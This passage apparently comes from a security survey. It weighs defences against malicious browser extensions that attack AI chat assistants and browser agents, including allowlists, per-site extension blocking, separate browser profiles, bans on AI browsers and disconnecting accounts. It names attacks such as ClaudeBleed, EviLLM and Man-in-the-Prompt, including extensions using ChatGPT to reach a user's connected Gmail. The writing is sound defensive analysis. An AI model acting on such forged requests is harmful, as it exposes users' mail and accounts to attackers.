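An organisation can allow only extensions that it has approved. This keeps out most unknown extensions, including imitations of popular AI tools, but staff have to wait while someone reviews each request. It also doesn't protect against an approved extension that turns malicious. Cyberhaven's customers had good reason to trust its extension before attackers altered it. Holding back updates for a few days would have kept out the altered version, which was active for about 25 hours, but would also have delayed fixes such as Anthropic's.

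Chrome also lets administrators name websites where extensions may not run. Blocking them on ChatGPT's website and claude.ai would stop ClaudeBleed, EviLLM's extension and Man-in-the-Prompt attacks on ChatGPT. It would also stop chat-harvesting extensions on those sites, without anyone having to identify the malicious ones. Individual users can limit an extension to certain sites, or let it run only when they click on it, but they have to do this for each extension.

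Blocking extensions disrupts users more on some sites than on others. Few people need extensions on a chat website, apart from prompt managers and password managers. Protecting Gemini in Gmail would mean blocking extensions across the user's whole mailbox, including security products that watch for data leaks. An administrator could exempt those products, but an attacker who took one over would then have access to the mailbox. Browser agents are even harder to protect this way, because they read pages all over the web and an extension can edit any page it has permission to change.

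Wiz advises people who experiment with AI browsers to use a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to their work email or bank. Extensions in one Chrome profile don't run in another, so a profile with no other extensions would also protect an assistant from the attacks in this survey. But the user has to switch between profiles, and the agent can't help with accounts that its profile isn't logged in to.

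A separate profile works only if the user keeps the assistant's account out of the everyday profile. Suppose someone connects Gmail to ChatGPT in a clean profile and later opens the same ChatGPT account in a profile full of extensions. The Gmail connection belongs to the account, so a malicious extension in the second profile could use ChatGPT to get the mail.

Some organisations may prefer to ban AI browsers. The consultancy Gartner recommended this in December 2025, according to Wiz, which warned that a blanket ban could stifle innovation. Wiz also quotes Kane Narraway, a security specialist who thought a ban was probably sensible but advised companies to plan for when a ban is no longer possible. A ban would prevent attacks on browser agents if it also covered the assistants in Chrome and Edge and extensions such as Claude in Chrome. Man-in-the-Prompt and EviLLM would still work, because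 they need only a chat website in an ordinary browser.

Connecting fewer accounts reduces what an attacker can gain from a forged request. The user loses some conveniences, such as asking ChatGPT about their mail. Any extension that can read the site can still read old conversations.

Disconnecting accounts offers less protection with a browser agent, because the agent can use any website where the user is already logged in. OpenAI therefore gave Atlas an optional mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins. In this mode it can still compare prices or read the news, but it can't answer an email or change a booking.
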